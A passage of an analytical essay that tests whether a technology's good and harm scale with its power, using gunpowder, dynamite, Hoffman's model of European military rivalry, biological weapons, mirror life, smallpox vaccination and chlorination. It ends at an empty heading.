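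If cost was the main obstacle, war may have helped to remove it. Philip Hoffman compares English gunpowder and spade prices between 1515 and 1791, and estimates that productivity grew about 0.8 per cent a year faster in making gunpowder than in making spades. If that rate stayed constant and prices followed it, the price of gunpowder relative to spades would have fallen by more than half between 1515 and 1627. However, English prices may be a poor guide to Hungarian ones. Hoffman also notes that saltpetre became cheaper, so the improvement may have come from producing and shipping saltpetre rather than from making powder.

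Civil engineers began using gunpowder after miners did. Their first large project with it was the Canal du Midi in southern France, finished in 1681. In Britain, James Brindley planned a canal tunnel at Harecastle in Staffordshire. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 dates the tunnel to 1776 and calls it the country's first navigable tunnel. The same article credits gunpowder with making large railway tunnels possible.

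### Dynamite

By the 1860s, engineers had machine drills and wanted a stronger explosive. Nitroglycerine was much stronger than gunpowder, but the liquid could explode if dropped. An explosion at Alfred Nobel's works in 1864 killed several people, including his younger brother. In 1867 Nobel patented dynamite, in which a chalky earth soaks up the nitroglycerine and makes it much safer to handle. A small detonator sets it off. Engineers soon used dynamite to dig the Gotthard railway tunnel through the Alps.

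Dynamite was more powerful than gunpowder, but it could not replace gunpowder in a gun. Gunpowder burns fast enough to push a bullet along a barrel, while dynamite explodes so much faster that it would probably burst the barrel. The same speed makes dynamite better for shattering rock, so for a while the more powerful explosive was also the better one for civil work. Soldiers still used dynamite to blow up bridges and railways, and terrorists used it too.

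This fits poorly with a strict reading of the proportionality claim, but the advantage did not last. Chemists developed high explosives for filling shells, and in 1887 Nobel patented ballistite, a smokeless propellant that contains nitroglycerine but burns slowly enough for guns.

Small changes in preparation also mattered. *Explosive Compounds for Engineering Purposes*, an 1869 article in Scientific American, describes a powder that its makers prepared one way for armies and another for mines. The military version exploded at the same temperature as ordinary gunpowder, while the mining version needed a higher temperature, which made accidents less likely.

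### How far the civil uses made up for the wars

About 540 years passed between the first European cannon in the 1320s and dynamite in 1867. For roughly 300 of those years, there is no record of successful blasting. The main civil use in that period was fireworks, so civil uses probably offset very little of gunpowder's harm.

After 1627 the balance is much harder to judge because it depends on the share of gunpowder used by miners and engineers, and nobody kept records from which we could work out that share for Europe as a whole. If it was a tenth, and all military use was harmful, each barrel they used would have had to do nine times as much good as each military barrel did harm for the total good to equal the total harm. If it was half, the good and harm per barrel would only have had to be equal. The share must have risen a great deal in the nineteenth century, when engineers were building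 railways and the great powers fought each other less often.

The harm is also hard to measure. People had fought enormous wars with swords and bows, so gunpowder is responsible only for the additional death and damage, and we don't know how many of the same wars would have happened without it. The benefit is hard to measure for the same reason, since miners would still have dug some of the tunnels with picks and fire. The harm and benefit also overlap, because the miners who blasted rock at Schemnitz were looking for precious metals, which rulers could spend on soldiers.

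Hoffman (2011) argues in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* that damage from war more than cancelled out the economic gains from a more productive arms industry, because fighting interrupted trade and destroyed capital. Even in 1752, a year of peace, France spent between 3 and 7 per cent of its national income on its military. Hoffman suggests that western Europe may have industrialised so quickly after 1815 partly because talented people could turn to civilian work.

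There were probably also some benefits, such as better metalworking and navies that protected trade. But EH.net's review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that such benefits are hard to verify and that military spending may have crowded out useful investment. My rough judgment is that there was heavy net harm before 1627, probably net harm until about 1800, and an uncertain balance after that.

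### Hoffman's tournament

By 1800, Europeans had conquered about 35 per cent of the globe. Hoffman thinks European diseases explain much of the conquest in the Americas, but he also thinks Europeans were better at making and using guns, fortresses and armed ships. That advantage needs explaining, since the Chinese had gunpowder first.

Hoffman thinks the usual explanation, that European states were always fighting each other, is incomplete. South-east Asian states were rivals in the eighteenth century and Latin American ones in the nineteenth, but neither group produced many military innovations. French farmers competed in busy markets for centuries with hardly any growth in productivity. He explains what was different about European rivalry by comparing it to a tournament in which the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing.

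In the model, which he develops in his 2015 book, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth W. The prize can be land, revenue or glory. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost, f, to set up an army and a tax system, and then chooses how much effort, z, to make. Each unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second ruler c₂, where c₁ is the lower. These costs are partly political, because subjects may resist new taxes. Each ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, Z = z₁ + z₂, so the first ruler expects to gain

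W(z₁/Z) − c₁z₁ − f.

He keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. An extra unit raises his chance of winning by z₂/Z², so he stops when Wz₂/Z² = c₁. By the same reasoning, the second ruler stops when Wz₁/Z² = c₂. Adding these two equations gives W/Z = c₁ + c₂, and therefore

Z = W/(c₁ + c₂).

A bigger prize makes both rulers try harder, and higher costs make them try less. The second ruler wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂). After paying for his effort, he expects to gain W[c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − f, so he will fight only if

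W ≥ f(1 + c₂/c₁)².

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

| | c₁ | c₂ | Smallest prize for which both fight | Total effort | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rulers, low costs | 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 15 and 15 |
| Equal rulers, high costs | 2 | 2 | 40 | 25 | 15 and 15 |
| Slightly unequal rulers | 1 | 1.5 | 62.5 | 40 | 26 and 6 |
| Very unequal rulers | 1 | 3 | 160 | no war | 90 and 0 |

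In the last row, the weaker ruler would expect to lose 3.75 by fighting, so he stays out and the stronger one wins the prize by paying only the fixed cost. This is roughly how Hoffman sees China under strong dynasties and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, where one side had conquered the others and ended the contest. The second row is more like eighteenth-century India, which had many wars but where raising taxes was politically difficult. Europe had several major states of similar strength, and its rulers had learned since childhood to seek glory in war and could raise money fairly easily. The rulers of major states also risked little personally if they lost.

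These sums exclude the damage to everyone else. A burned village affects a ruler's decision only if it reduces the prize or makes his own subjects harder to tax. In the first row, both rulers expect to gain by fighting, but the war could still leave their countries much worse off.

Hoffman then connects effort to invention. Each unit of effort gives the rulers another chance to discover an improvement, whose size lies between zero and some limit, a, that depends on the technology. Afterwards, the others copy the winner's methods and a new round begins. Suppose, for simplicity, that every size up to the limit is equally likely. The best of Z discoveries will then on average have a size of

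aZ/(Z + 1).

This is 0.98a with 50 units of effort and 0.83a with 5. More effort brings the rulers closer to the limit but never above it. Mounted archers had been refining their methods for many centuries, so the limit for archery was low. Gunpowder was new, and there was much more to learn about it.

China's most dangerous enemies were usually nomads from the north. Early guns were slow and heavy, so they were not much use against horsemen who could ride away. Hoffman says cavalry and mounted archers worked far better in these wars, but their weapons and tactics changed little until the repeating rifle appeared in the nineteenth century. Chinese emperors could therefore spend a great deal on defence without learning much about guns.

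Scheidel (2017), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, another review of Hoffman's book, finds the case powerful but is less persuaded by its account of how these unusual conditions arose in Europe. The formula takes the rulers' costs and the prize as given, and doesn't explain why no emperor united Europe as emperors repeatedly united China.

### What the prices show

If the tournament made European arms makers more productive, guns should have become cheaper relative to the labour and materials that went into them. Hoffman tests this with prices from England, France and Germany. The test works only if gunsmiths competed, since otherwise a lower price might only mean a lower profit. He argues that there were many small workshops and that newcomers could enter the trade.

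French artillery makers became about 0.6 per cent more productive each year between 1463 and 1785. The rate was 0.8 per cent for English pistols, and 1.4 per cent for English artillery between 1382 and 1439. It was only an estimated 0.1 per cent for French muskets, but productivity in large pre-industrial sectors rarely grew much faster than that over long periods. Makers of early handguns in Frankfurt became 3 per cent more productive each year between 1399 and 1431, mainly by learning to use less copper, which was probably dangerous because early guns often blew up.

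Weapons also improved in ways not reflected in these prices. Around 1600, a French musketeer could fire about one shot a minute, half the shots misfired, and there were only 0.4 guns per infantryman. That makes 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 successful shots a minute per infantryman. By 1750, every infantryman had a gun and the figure was 2, ten times as high. Most of the increase came from simple inventions such as the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet, which let armies replace their pikemen with men carrying guns.

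There are far fewer gun prices from Asia. The Chinese ones come from Xu Guangqi, an official who wanted the Ming army to adopt Western weapons against the Manchus. Hoffman compares the guns by how much food the price of each would have bought.

| Place and date | Price in grams of silver | Price in food (England 1620–21 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1619 | 150 | 549 |
| China, 1630 | 374 | 852 |
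| France, 1601–25 | 86 | 96 |
| England, 1620–21 | 76 | 100 |
| India, 1819 | 54 | 50 |
| Britain, 1796–1807 | 74 | 34 |

The two Chinese figures fall to 345 and 535 after adjusting for the higher cost of flour than unprocessed wheat. Muskets were therefore between three and nine times as expensive in China as in France and England. But much of this gap comes from cheap rice. In silver, the Chinese musket of 1619 cost only about twice as much as the English one. Hoffman warns that the 1630 price may be for a special weapon, and that there are too few prices for a firm conclusion.

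He puts more weight on who hired whom. Ottoman, Indian and Chinese rulers employed European gunfounders and officers, and hardly any experts went the other way. Ming and Qing emperors even asked Jesuit missionaries to help make cannon. The Jesuits had learned about cannon from books, and the Chinese craftsmen who cast the metal may have been as good as any in Europe. The missionaries could offer information about designing and testing guns, which Europeans had learned from experience in war.

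This evidence fits the tournament model, but it would also fit many other explanations of why European gunsmiths improved, because the prices measure how fast weapons got better and not rivalry.

### Andrade's later date

The historian Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), agrees with Hoffman that war drives military innovation but disagrees about when China fell behind. Hoffman thinks this had happened by the late seventeenth century, if not before, while Andrade puts the decisive gap after about 1750.

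Andrade links China's progress in guns to how often it was at war. Chinese armies developed guns during centuries of fighting that lasted into the early Ming dynasty. From about 1450 they fought less, and Europeans moved ahead for a time. After 1550 war became frequent again, and the Chinese copied and improved European guns and trained musketeers to fire in turn. Andrade calls this a period of parity. In 1662, Chinese forces drove the Dutch from their main fort on Taiwan, although the siege took nine months because the Dutch had better fortifications. Then the Qing dynasty defeated its main rivals, and a long peace followed from about 1760. Europeans kept fighting and began to study the flight of cannonballs scientifically. When the first Opium War began in 1839, British guns were far better than Chinese ones.

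Reed College contrasts this with an older view, which blamed China's decline on an inward-looking imperial culture. Culture alone does not easily explain why innovation slowed, recovered and slowed again.

Andrade also argues that city walls explain why Europeans built bigger cannon early on. Chinese cities had very thick walls of packed earth, which early cannon could barely damage. Medieval European walls were thinner and made of stone, which breaks. Heavy guns were therefore worth building in Europe but not in China, where gunsmiths concentrated on smaller weapons for use against people.

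The evidence for parity is open to doubt. *Age of Gunpowder*, a review of the book, objects that Andrade relies on a few skirmishes between Chinese or Korean troops and Dutch or Russian ones. A small colonial garrison is a weak test of what a large European army could have done. But Hoffman has only two Chinese musket prices, so neither he nor Andrade has much direct evidence about the relative strength of the armies.

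### Rivalry and chemistry

Hoffman compares Europe and China, which had the same technology but different incentives. They also differed in their enemies, walls, taxes and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of incentives. Andrade avoids some of this problem by comparing China with itself at different times, because the walls and the northern frontier stayed where they were. However, Portuguese guns reached China in the early sixteenth century, shortly before the recovery began. War may have made the Chinese keener to improve their guns, but they also had better guns to copy.

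Wars fought under similar incentives but with different technologies also show that rivalry produces little progress unless the technology rewards the effort. Chinese emperors and nomads had strong reasons to find better ways to fight each other, but for centuries their wars produced only small improvements in archery and cavalry. European rulers were similarly determined to improve their guns, and they increased their infantry's firepower tenfold in 150 years.

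Rivalry therefore explains how fast the weapons improved, but rivals wanted them because of gunpowder's chemistry. Gunpowder carries its own oxygen and turns into gas when it burns, so inside a tube it will throw a ball through armour or a thin stone wall, whoever lights it. Rulers who wanted to win wars had good reason to pay for that, and no treaty or tax would have made them as interested in a better plough. But chemistry does not explain why China and Europe differed in how well they used gunpowder, or how long it took to reach miners.

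The case also shows a weakness in treating power and use as separate. European rulers made gunpowder more powerful because they were using it to fight one another, and that rivalry also kept its share of good use low. The miners at Schemnitz benefited from three centuries of work that others had done for war.

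## Biological weapons and vaccines: great power that leans one way

It is much harder to think of a peaceful use for a virus engineered to start a pandemic than for gunpowder, which miners eventually adopted. If the virus spread easily and killed most of the people it infected, it could do more harm than any gun, but it couldn't dig a tunnel or treat an illness. This example counts even against the weak reading of the proportionality claim, on which a more powerful technology can do more good as well as more harm.

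### A weapon with no second use

The objection needs a measure of the virus's power that doesn't depend on its killing people, such as how many people a single release can reach. If each infected person infects three others, the tenth round of infections alone includes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 people, and nobody has to manufacture or deliver anything after the release. By this measure, an equally contagious virus that protected people would be just as powerful as one that killed them.

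Suppose, generously, that the engineered virus offers one unit of benefit for every hundred units of harm, so b = 0.01 and h = 1. The break-even share of good use is then 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Floridi, who thinks every technology has a good and an evil vector, could put this virus close to the evil extreme, next to Kafka's machine.

Lethal viruses have some good uses against other species. Nielsen mentions a Californian strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly all the European rabbits it infects. In 1950, Australian scientists deliberately released a different strain, which killed hundreds of millions of rabbits that were ruining farmland. But a virus that kills people has no comparable good use.

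A government might also threaten to release the virus to deter attacks, but this would work only if the enemy knew about the threat and believed it. A country that released a contagious virus would endanger its own people too, unless it alone had a vaccine. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology suggests that an apocalyptic cult might accept this danger, and gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and twice attempted anthrax attacks. According to Nielsen, Aum had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise, and its leaders had moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. A weapon that ordinary armies don't want may have a low q as well as a bad tilt, because the people most willing to use it have the worst intentions.

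### Moving from the weapon to the biology

A defender of the proportionality claim can reply that designing such a virus requires a very good understanding of biology, which also leads to medicines. This reply is strongest when applied to knowledge, as the earlier example of viruses engineered for medicine showed.

Techniques are also dual use, though less evenly. Factories grow microbes in steel tanks to make vaccines, insulin and beer, and a weapons programme needs similar tanks. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq made botulinum toxin at a plant meant for producing foot-and-mouth vaccine. The United States made the opposite change in the early 1970s, turning part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, into a cancer research centre. Even self-spreading viruses may have a good use. Spanish researchers have tested a contagious vaccine on wild rabbits, and letting it spread would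 be far easier than catching and injecting them all.

The reply fails for the finished weapon. A bomb full of dried anthrax spores can't protect anyone from anthrax, even though other people used the same science to make a vaccine.

Nothing could refute the claim if its defenders may answer every bad artefact by pointing to the good knowledge behind it, and every harmless artefact by pointing to something dangerous that shares its science. We should therefore decide before looking at the evidence whether the claim is about artefacts, techniques or broad fields of knowledge. It is false for artefacts, doubtful for techniques and fairly plausible for broad fields.

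The invented values below show how extremes can average out across a field that makes only two products possible, a vaccine and a weapon.

| | Potential benefit | Potential harm | Tilt (b/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Weapon | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Both together | 101 | 101 | 1 |

The field is perfectly balanced, although neither product is. That is no reason to make the weapon, since a society that made only the vaccine would get 100 units of potential benefit for 1 of potential harm. Discovering a second vaccine like the first would also raise the field's tilt to 201/102, or almost 2. The strict reading would require every field to have the same tilt, and there is no obvious reason why botany and nuclear physics should.

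Knowledge can also be one-sided when it is specific enough. A complete set of instructions for making a pandemic virus is knowledge, but it would help an attacker much more than a doctor. Some developers of biological AI models filter their training data for this reason. Whether something is one-sided therefore probably depends on how general it is, and knowledge tends to be more general than the things people make with it.

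### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, treats the three levels differently. Its first article forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention doesn't list forbidden microbes or ban any field of biology, and its members promise to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes.

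Under this rule, a laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government can't justify holding several tonnes of it that way. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. A list of banned agents would have needed another entry each time biologists created a new agent, and would have hindered doctors who study the diseases those agents cause.

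The same article bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for small quantities. A defensive laboratory may need a gram of anthrax, but it has no obvious need for a missile warhead to carry it. The drafters judged microbes by what people intended to do with them and weapons by their design. This is sensible because the technology's tilt depends so much on whether one is considering the microbe or the weapon.

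A purpose test is weak because inspectors can't tell what a biological agent is for by examining it. They can measure quantities, but the Convention gives nobody the routine right to do so. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose defence and commercial secrets.

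### Two superpowers, one kind of weapon

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and limited American work to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States, which had been developing them since the Second World War, then destroyed its stockpile.

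American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that an aircraft could spread an agent over a very large area, but generals could not rely on biological weapons. Infected soldiers may keep fighting for days before they fall ill, and a change in the wind can blow the agent to the wrong place. In 1942, a Japanese biological attack in eastern China reportedly killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers.

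The United States also had less to gain from these weapons than most countries, because it already had nuclear ones. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford an expensive one, so renouncing it was in America's interest as well as everyone else's. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that governments will give up a harmful technology when doing so goes against their own interests.

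The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it kept developing biological ones. It signed the Convention in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines while secretly working on weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military was responsible.

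Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their weapons programme. Anyone who believed this could see the Soviet programme as a way to keep up. The institutes and their budgets also gave many officials a reason to continue. These pressures resemble the military rivalry that improved European guns, and they help explain why two countries with the same biological knowledge and similar nuclear arsenals behaved so differently.

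The Soviet programme suggests that some people saw a military use for biological weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons had much benefit, even for the Soviet Union. The government hid them for two decades, so they couldn't deter enemies who didn't know they existed. Incentives explain who made the weapons, but neither government's incentives gave the weapons a good use.

### The mousepox experiment

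Researchers sometimes discover something dangerous by accident. Around 2000, Australian scientists were trying to control plagues of mice with a contagious virus that would make the mice infertile. They altered mousepox, which normally causes only mild illness in some strains of mice. The altered virus weakened the animals' immune response and killed mice that should have resisted it, including some vaccinated mice.

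Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Nobody knows whether the same kind of change would have the same effect on smallpox. If it did, the vaccine that countries stockpile for emergencies might no longer protect everyone. The scientists worried about this before deciding to publish. Their paper appeared in a virology journal in early 2001, several months before someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians and killed five people.

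Critics said that the paper gave weapons programmes an idea they might not have had and enough detail to try it. Its defenders replied that experts could have guessed the result from earlier publications, and that other scientists needed to know about the danger to avoid repeating the accident or to prepare treatments. Both arguments are reasonable. Publication helps everyone who reads the paper, so its value depends on whether defenders can do more with the information than attackers. More than twenty years later, no attack is known to have used the paper's findings, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a secret programme would not disclose its sources.

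The experiment also shows a gap in judging research by its purpose. Pest control is a peaceful purpose, so the scientists did nothing that the Convention forbids. The US Government's policy, issued in July 2026, instead classifies research by its likely outcome. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of, for example, making a vaccine less effective against a biological agent, if the result could have significant negative consequences for society. Whether a mouse virus could have such consequences is debatable. But if a funded project might unexpectedly meet the definition, the scientist in charge must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

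Outcome tests can also hinder vaccine development, since developers often need to know how a pathogen might escape a vaccine. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, and an independent panel can review borderline projects. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. He may be right about some projects, but better facilities would not have made the mousepox result less useful to an attacker once it was published.

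### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest recent case of scientists separating a useful technique from a dangerous product. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the reversed form. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

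Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body's enzymes, which evolved to fit the normal forms, don't break them down easily. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they could last longer in patients and cause fewer side effects. A mirror bacterium could be used to manufacture these molecules. Supporters of mirror life once hoped for much more. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis presented it as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms and could be the basis of an industry free from infection.

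Mirror bacteria seemed safe because they were not expected to interact normally with other life, but that is now the main reason to fear them. Immune systems may fail to recognise them, and the viruses and microbes that usually kill bacteria may leave them alone. They could still grow on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. They wrote that nobody should create them, even with built-in safety measures, unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards making them.

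The same chemistry would therefore make both a mirror drug and a mirror bacterium hard for the body to destroy, as the proportionality claim would predict. But only the bacterium can multiply, which greatly increases the potential harm. It adds very little to the potential benefit because, as WHO points out, chemists may be able to make enough mirror molecules without the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins at a biotechnology company, said in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the debate is easier than most because the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the bacteria are the reverse.

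Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, using three questions they first developed for experiments on dangerous pathogens. They ask whether the research addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have discussed its risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. Most mirror molecules largely pass these tests. Mirror organisms fail the first because there should be safer ways to make the molecules. They also fail the third because the strictest laboratories might contain a small culture but are impractical for making a commercial product in bulk, which is the main reason anybody would want the organism.

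Since the warning, scientific bodies and governments have taken the following steps.

| Date | Decision or recommendation |
|---|---|
| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee recommends a precautionary global moratorium |
| 2025 | A declaration from a biotechnology conference at Asilomar opposes creating mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| 2025 | Several American funders say they will not pay for research aimed at creating it |
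| February 2026 | WHO says that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers call for international "red lines" |
| July 2026 | The US Government prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

This is a sharp change of direction. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. But most of the steps in the table are only recommendations. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed on a moratorium. The American ban applies to federally funded research, and the US Government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations will need further legislation.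 The ban also exempts purely computational work, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that is preparing recommendations on where governments should set limits. Some experts have suggested a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention. The Convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but a scientist who made them out of curiosity could say the purpose was peaceful. A government could answer that if chemists can get the same benefits more safely, mirror bacteria are a type of agent with no peaceful justification.

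Most of the remaining disagreement is about techniques. To build a mirror cell, someone would probably need a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would also make it easier to manufacture mirror medicines outside cells. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Participants in a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) discussed a possible "slippery slope" from molecules to living cells. Oehm wants a limit well before the final step, because with a limit just before it, going slightly too far would put the world in danger.

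The danger is uncertain. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should still work and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Imperiale and Casadevall agree that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but think the remaining type of immune response would probably not be enough to rely on. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would be effective, and that Fady's organisation is offering grants for experiments on these questions that don't bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell. As for benefits, Rigouts and Becker (2026) mention optimism about further uses, such as long-term information storage, in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*.

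Mirror bacteria are therefore a weaker counterexample than smallpox, which has killed people. They are more useful as evidence of how people respond when a technology seems to lean heavily towards harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. No army or company depends on mirror bacteria. There is also time to act, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to create them in ten to thirty years.

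### Smallpox vaccination

If some technologies can do great harm and almost no good, the reverse may be true of others. Smallpox vaccination is probably the best candidate. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the letter in Issues in Science and Technology puts the figure at half a billion. The disease was still killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its eradication campaign in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

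If smallpox had kept killing two million people a year from 1980 to 2026, it would have killed 92 million more people. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, or little more than three dollars for each death averted. The true number could be lower, because ordinary vaccination would have continued and might have reduced the toll, or higher, because the world's population has almost doubled.

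Smallpox and its vaccine make an unusually fair comparison because the vaccine contains a live virus so closely related to smallpox that infection with one protects against the other. Both viruses have infected hundreds of millions of people and changed their immune systems, but the vaccine usually leaves a sore arm, while smallpox killed up to a third of its victims. Smallpox is more powerful in one way, because it spreads by itself, whereas someone has to give each dose of the vaccine. But if power means how many people a virus has reached, the two have similar power and very different tilts, which the strict reading rules out.

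The vaccine did some harm even when doctors used it well. It killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time, so vaccinating a billion people would have killed about a thousand. In the formula with side effects, s was small but not zero. Manufacturing mistakes also caused harm. In 1955, an American company sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which killed ten people and paralysed many more. These harms required no misuse, but they were tiny compared with the number of deaths the two vaccines prevented.

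Vaccines are harder to misuse deliberately. In 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Scientists later found that the bacteria matched a weakened strain used to vaccinate livestock. The cult intended to kill people and had the money and a sprayer, but the strain was bad at killing people, so the outcome depended on the technology itself as well as how it was used.

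Even if a vaccine makes a poor weapon, people can misuse a vaccination programme. In 2011, the US Central Intelligence Agency used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden's family. When this became public, it increased suspicion of real vaccinators, including those working against polio. An army could also vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. This would make a biological attack more practical, but only for an army that also had the pathogen.

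Eradicating smallpox created another danger. Countries stopped vaccinating, so most people alive today have no protection, which made the virus a more effective weapon than it had been in 1967. The Soviet Union had proposed the global eradication campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, helping to save tens of millions of people. According to Alibek, it was also producing smallpox for its weapons programme during the same period.

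However, the harm in this case would come from smallpox, and the vaccine is still the best defence against it. The remaining danger can also be controlled. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus, and the new American policy denies federal funds to projects that would recreate an eradicated agent with serious consequences for society. A smallpox vaccine can be misused, but in each of these cases something else, such as a spy agency's plan or a stock of the virus, would cause most of the damage.

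### Clean water and poison gas

Chlorine in drinking water kills the microbes that cause typhoid and cholera. Jersey City began chlorinating its whole supply in 1908, and other cities soon followed. Researchers disagree about how many lives this saved. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. A later reanalysis by Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees found a much smaller effect, most of it from filtration. But the benefit may be large where water is still dirty. A more recent review of trials in poorer countries, led by Michael Kremer, found that treating water, usually with chlorine, cut deaths among young children by roughly a quarter.

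Chlorinated water is extremely hard to turn into a weapon. A typical dose is about one milligram of chlorine per litre, so extracting one tonne would mean processing a billion litres, enough to fill 400 Olympic swimming pools. Chlorination can form by-products that may slightly raise the risk of cancer, but the risk from untreated water is generally much greater.

The waterworks is different because it may store chlorine as compressed gas. In April 1915, the German army released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, killing many hundreds of soldiers in the first large gas attack of the First World War. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine tanks to truck bombs. Officials reportedly held up chlorine shipments because they feared more attacks, and cholera spread in areas where supplies were short.

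Chlorination therefore looks like a strong counterexample if we judge only the treated water, but a much weaker one if we judge the supply chain. This objection applies less to vaccines, whose most dangerous ingredient is often a weakened microbe. Even chlorination doesn't require tanks of chlorine gas. Some waterworks disinfect with a solution similar to household bleach, which can still hurt people but can't drift across a city as a cloud of gas.

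## Whether harm grows faster than benefit as power rises

Vaccines and biological weapons show that technologies of similar power can have a very different balance of benefit and harm. But we can't infer from them whether that balance tends to get worse as technologies become more powerful.

### When the line bends

As the first section showed, a technology can go from good to bad just by becoming more powerful if harm grows with the square of power. To see how long the change might take, let potential benefit be P and potential harm kP², where k is a small constant. The net value is then

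V = qP − (1 − q)kP².

With q = 0.9 and k = 0.01, this becomes V = 0.9P − 0.001P². An extra unit of power adds 0.9 to the benefit and about 0.002P to the harm. Value peaks when these are equal, at P = 0.9/0.002 = 450. It falls to zero when 0.9P = 0.001P², at P = 900.

| Power | Good done | Harm done | Net value | Share of good use needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 50% |
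| 450 | 405 | 202.5 | 202.5 | 82% |
| 900 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,000 | −2,200 | 95% |

At power levels between 450 and 900, the technology still does more good than harm, but each increase in power makes it less valuable. Proving that a technology is good overall therefore does not prove that a stronger version would be better. Better behaviour can make up for this up to a point. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, value peaks at a power of 4,950 and stays positive up to 9,900. But at a power of one million, people would have to use the technology well 99.99 per cent of the time to break even.

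The square is an assumption, and the usual argument for it, that destruction is easier than construction, is weaker than it looks. In a discussion on Econlib (2015), the economist Dan Klein worried about a "vast asymmetry between production and destruction", which might one day let anyone with a device the size of a softball destroy a city block. A house, for example, takes months to build and an hour to burn down. But if destruction is always ten times easier than construction, h is ten times b and the line is still straight. The line bends only if the gap widens as power grows.

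The gap between harm and benefit may widen as power rises because benefits reach a limit. In the earlier example of temperature control, a doctor can cure a patient's fever only once. Harm has a limit too, since nobody can kill more people than there are, so it can't keep growing as kP² indefinitely. But reaching that limit would end a society, whereas a society can keep enjoying benefits after they stop growing.

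### Harm that nobody can undo

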